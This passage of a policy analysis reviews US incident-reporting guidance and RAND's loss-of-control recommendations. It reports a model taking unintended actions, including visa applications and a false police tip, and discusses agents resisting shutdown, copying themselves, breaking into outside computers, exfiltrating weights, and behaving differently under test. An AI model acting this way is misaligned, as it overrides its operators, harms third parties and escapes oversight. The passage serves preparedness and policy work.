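After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and other unintended actions in October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. Hoefer reports that the task force then assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to work out how companies should report incidents to federal officials. The October guidance came out the next day.

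"Must" is stronger than anything in the guidance, but no federal law appears to require such reports, so compliance depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the White House. The demand could also confuse developers about whether to report to the task force, the three agencies behind the guidance, a state office, or all of them. Michael's process could simplify this if it sends every report to the FBI and CISA at once, but if it keeps reports at the Pentagon, it could delay the agencies that handle most of the domestic response.

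A company also can't disclose an incident it hasn't detected. Anthropic didn't notice its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police until late September, by which time most of the delay had passed.

Near-miss reports could help with this over time. Hoefer argues that collecting them would show which controls keep failing and which catch problems. GovAI, a research group whose work he cites, wants governments to encourage companies to report early and candidly. But a prosecutor or a victim's lawyer might also learn from a candid report exactly what the company knew and when. Companies may therefore write short, cautious reports unless Congress limits how others can use them. But too much protection would let a careless developer avoid responsibility by reporting first.

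### How this compares with RAND's advice

A week after the White House published its plan, Somani and colleagues at RAND recommended preparations specifically for loss of control. Their recommendations are a better standard for judging readiness than the plan's list, which covered AI incidents in general.

| RAND's recommendation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agree on a definition of loss of control and signs for detecting it | Partly done: the October guidance defines a control incident, but this is broader than loss of control |
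| Developers set escalation rules and hold regular exercises | Recommended in the October guidance, but voluntary |
| Governments consider mandatory reporting | In force in California, with New York and Illinois to follow; no federal law appears to require it |
| Create disclosure channels and protect whistleblowers | Partly done through state laws |
| Track computing resources | No general federal rule on checking cloud customers appears to be in force |
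| Prepare fast, flexible ways to contain a system | Recommended to developers; little public evidence of preparation for copies on other people's machines |
| Protect model weights from theft | Partly covered by practice 1 |
| Improve coordination between industries and countries | Some joint guidance and workshops; no public international plan for an escape |

The agencies have made the most progress on what developers should do before and during an incident, and less on defining when a company's problem becomes a national emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for that in 2025, and the October guidance lists common severity scores as an area for future work. For now, each developer can write its own severity scale, so one company might call an incident serious when another would call it routine.

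A shared rule could be fairly simple. For example, a developer could call the FBI and CISA immediately if a model's weights leave its network without permission, one of its agents breaks into an outside computer, or an attempt to shut an agent down fails. Staff can check each of these without estimating how many people might die. Some calls would be false alarms, which CISA has few people to handle, but they would do much less harm than a week's delay with a system that is copying itself.

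Exercises would show whether such a rule worked, and RAND wants developers to hold them regularly. CISA's two AI exercises led to a playbook about sharing information, and RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise tested cabinet-level decisions. No public exercise is known to have brought together FBI investigators, CISA's technical staff, a developer and several cloud companies to find and remove copies of an AI system. They could try this on an isolated network with an open-weight model, much as Guan and colleagues did with their worm, and measure how long each step took.

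Somani and colleagues also caution against relying too much on containment. They write that firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, and that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, so controls that worked in every drill could still fail in a real incident. They therefore recommend more research on containment, which none of the measures in the White House's incident-response plan would directly provide.
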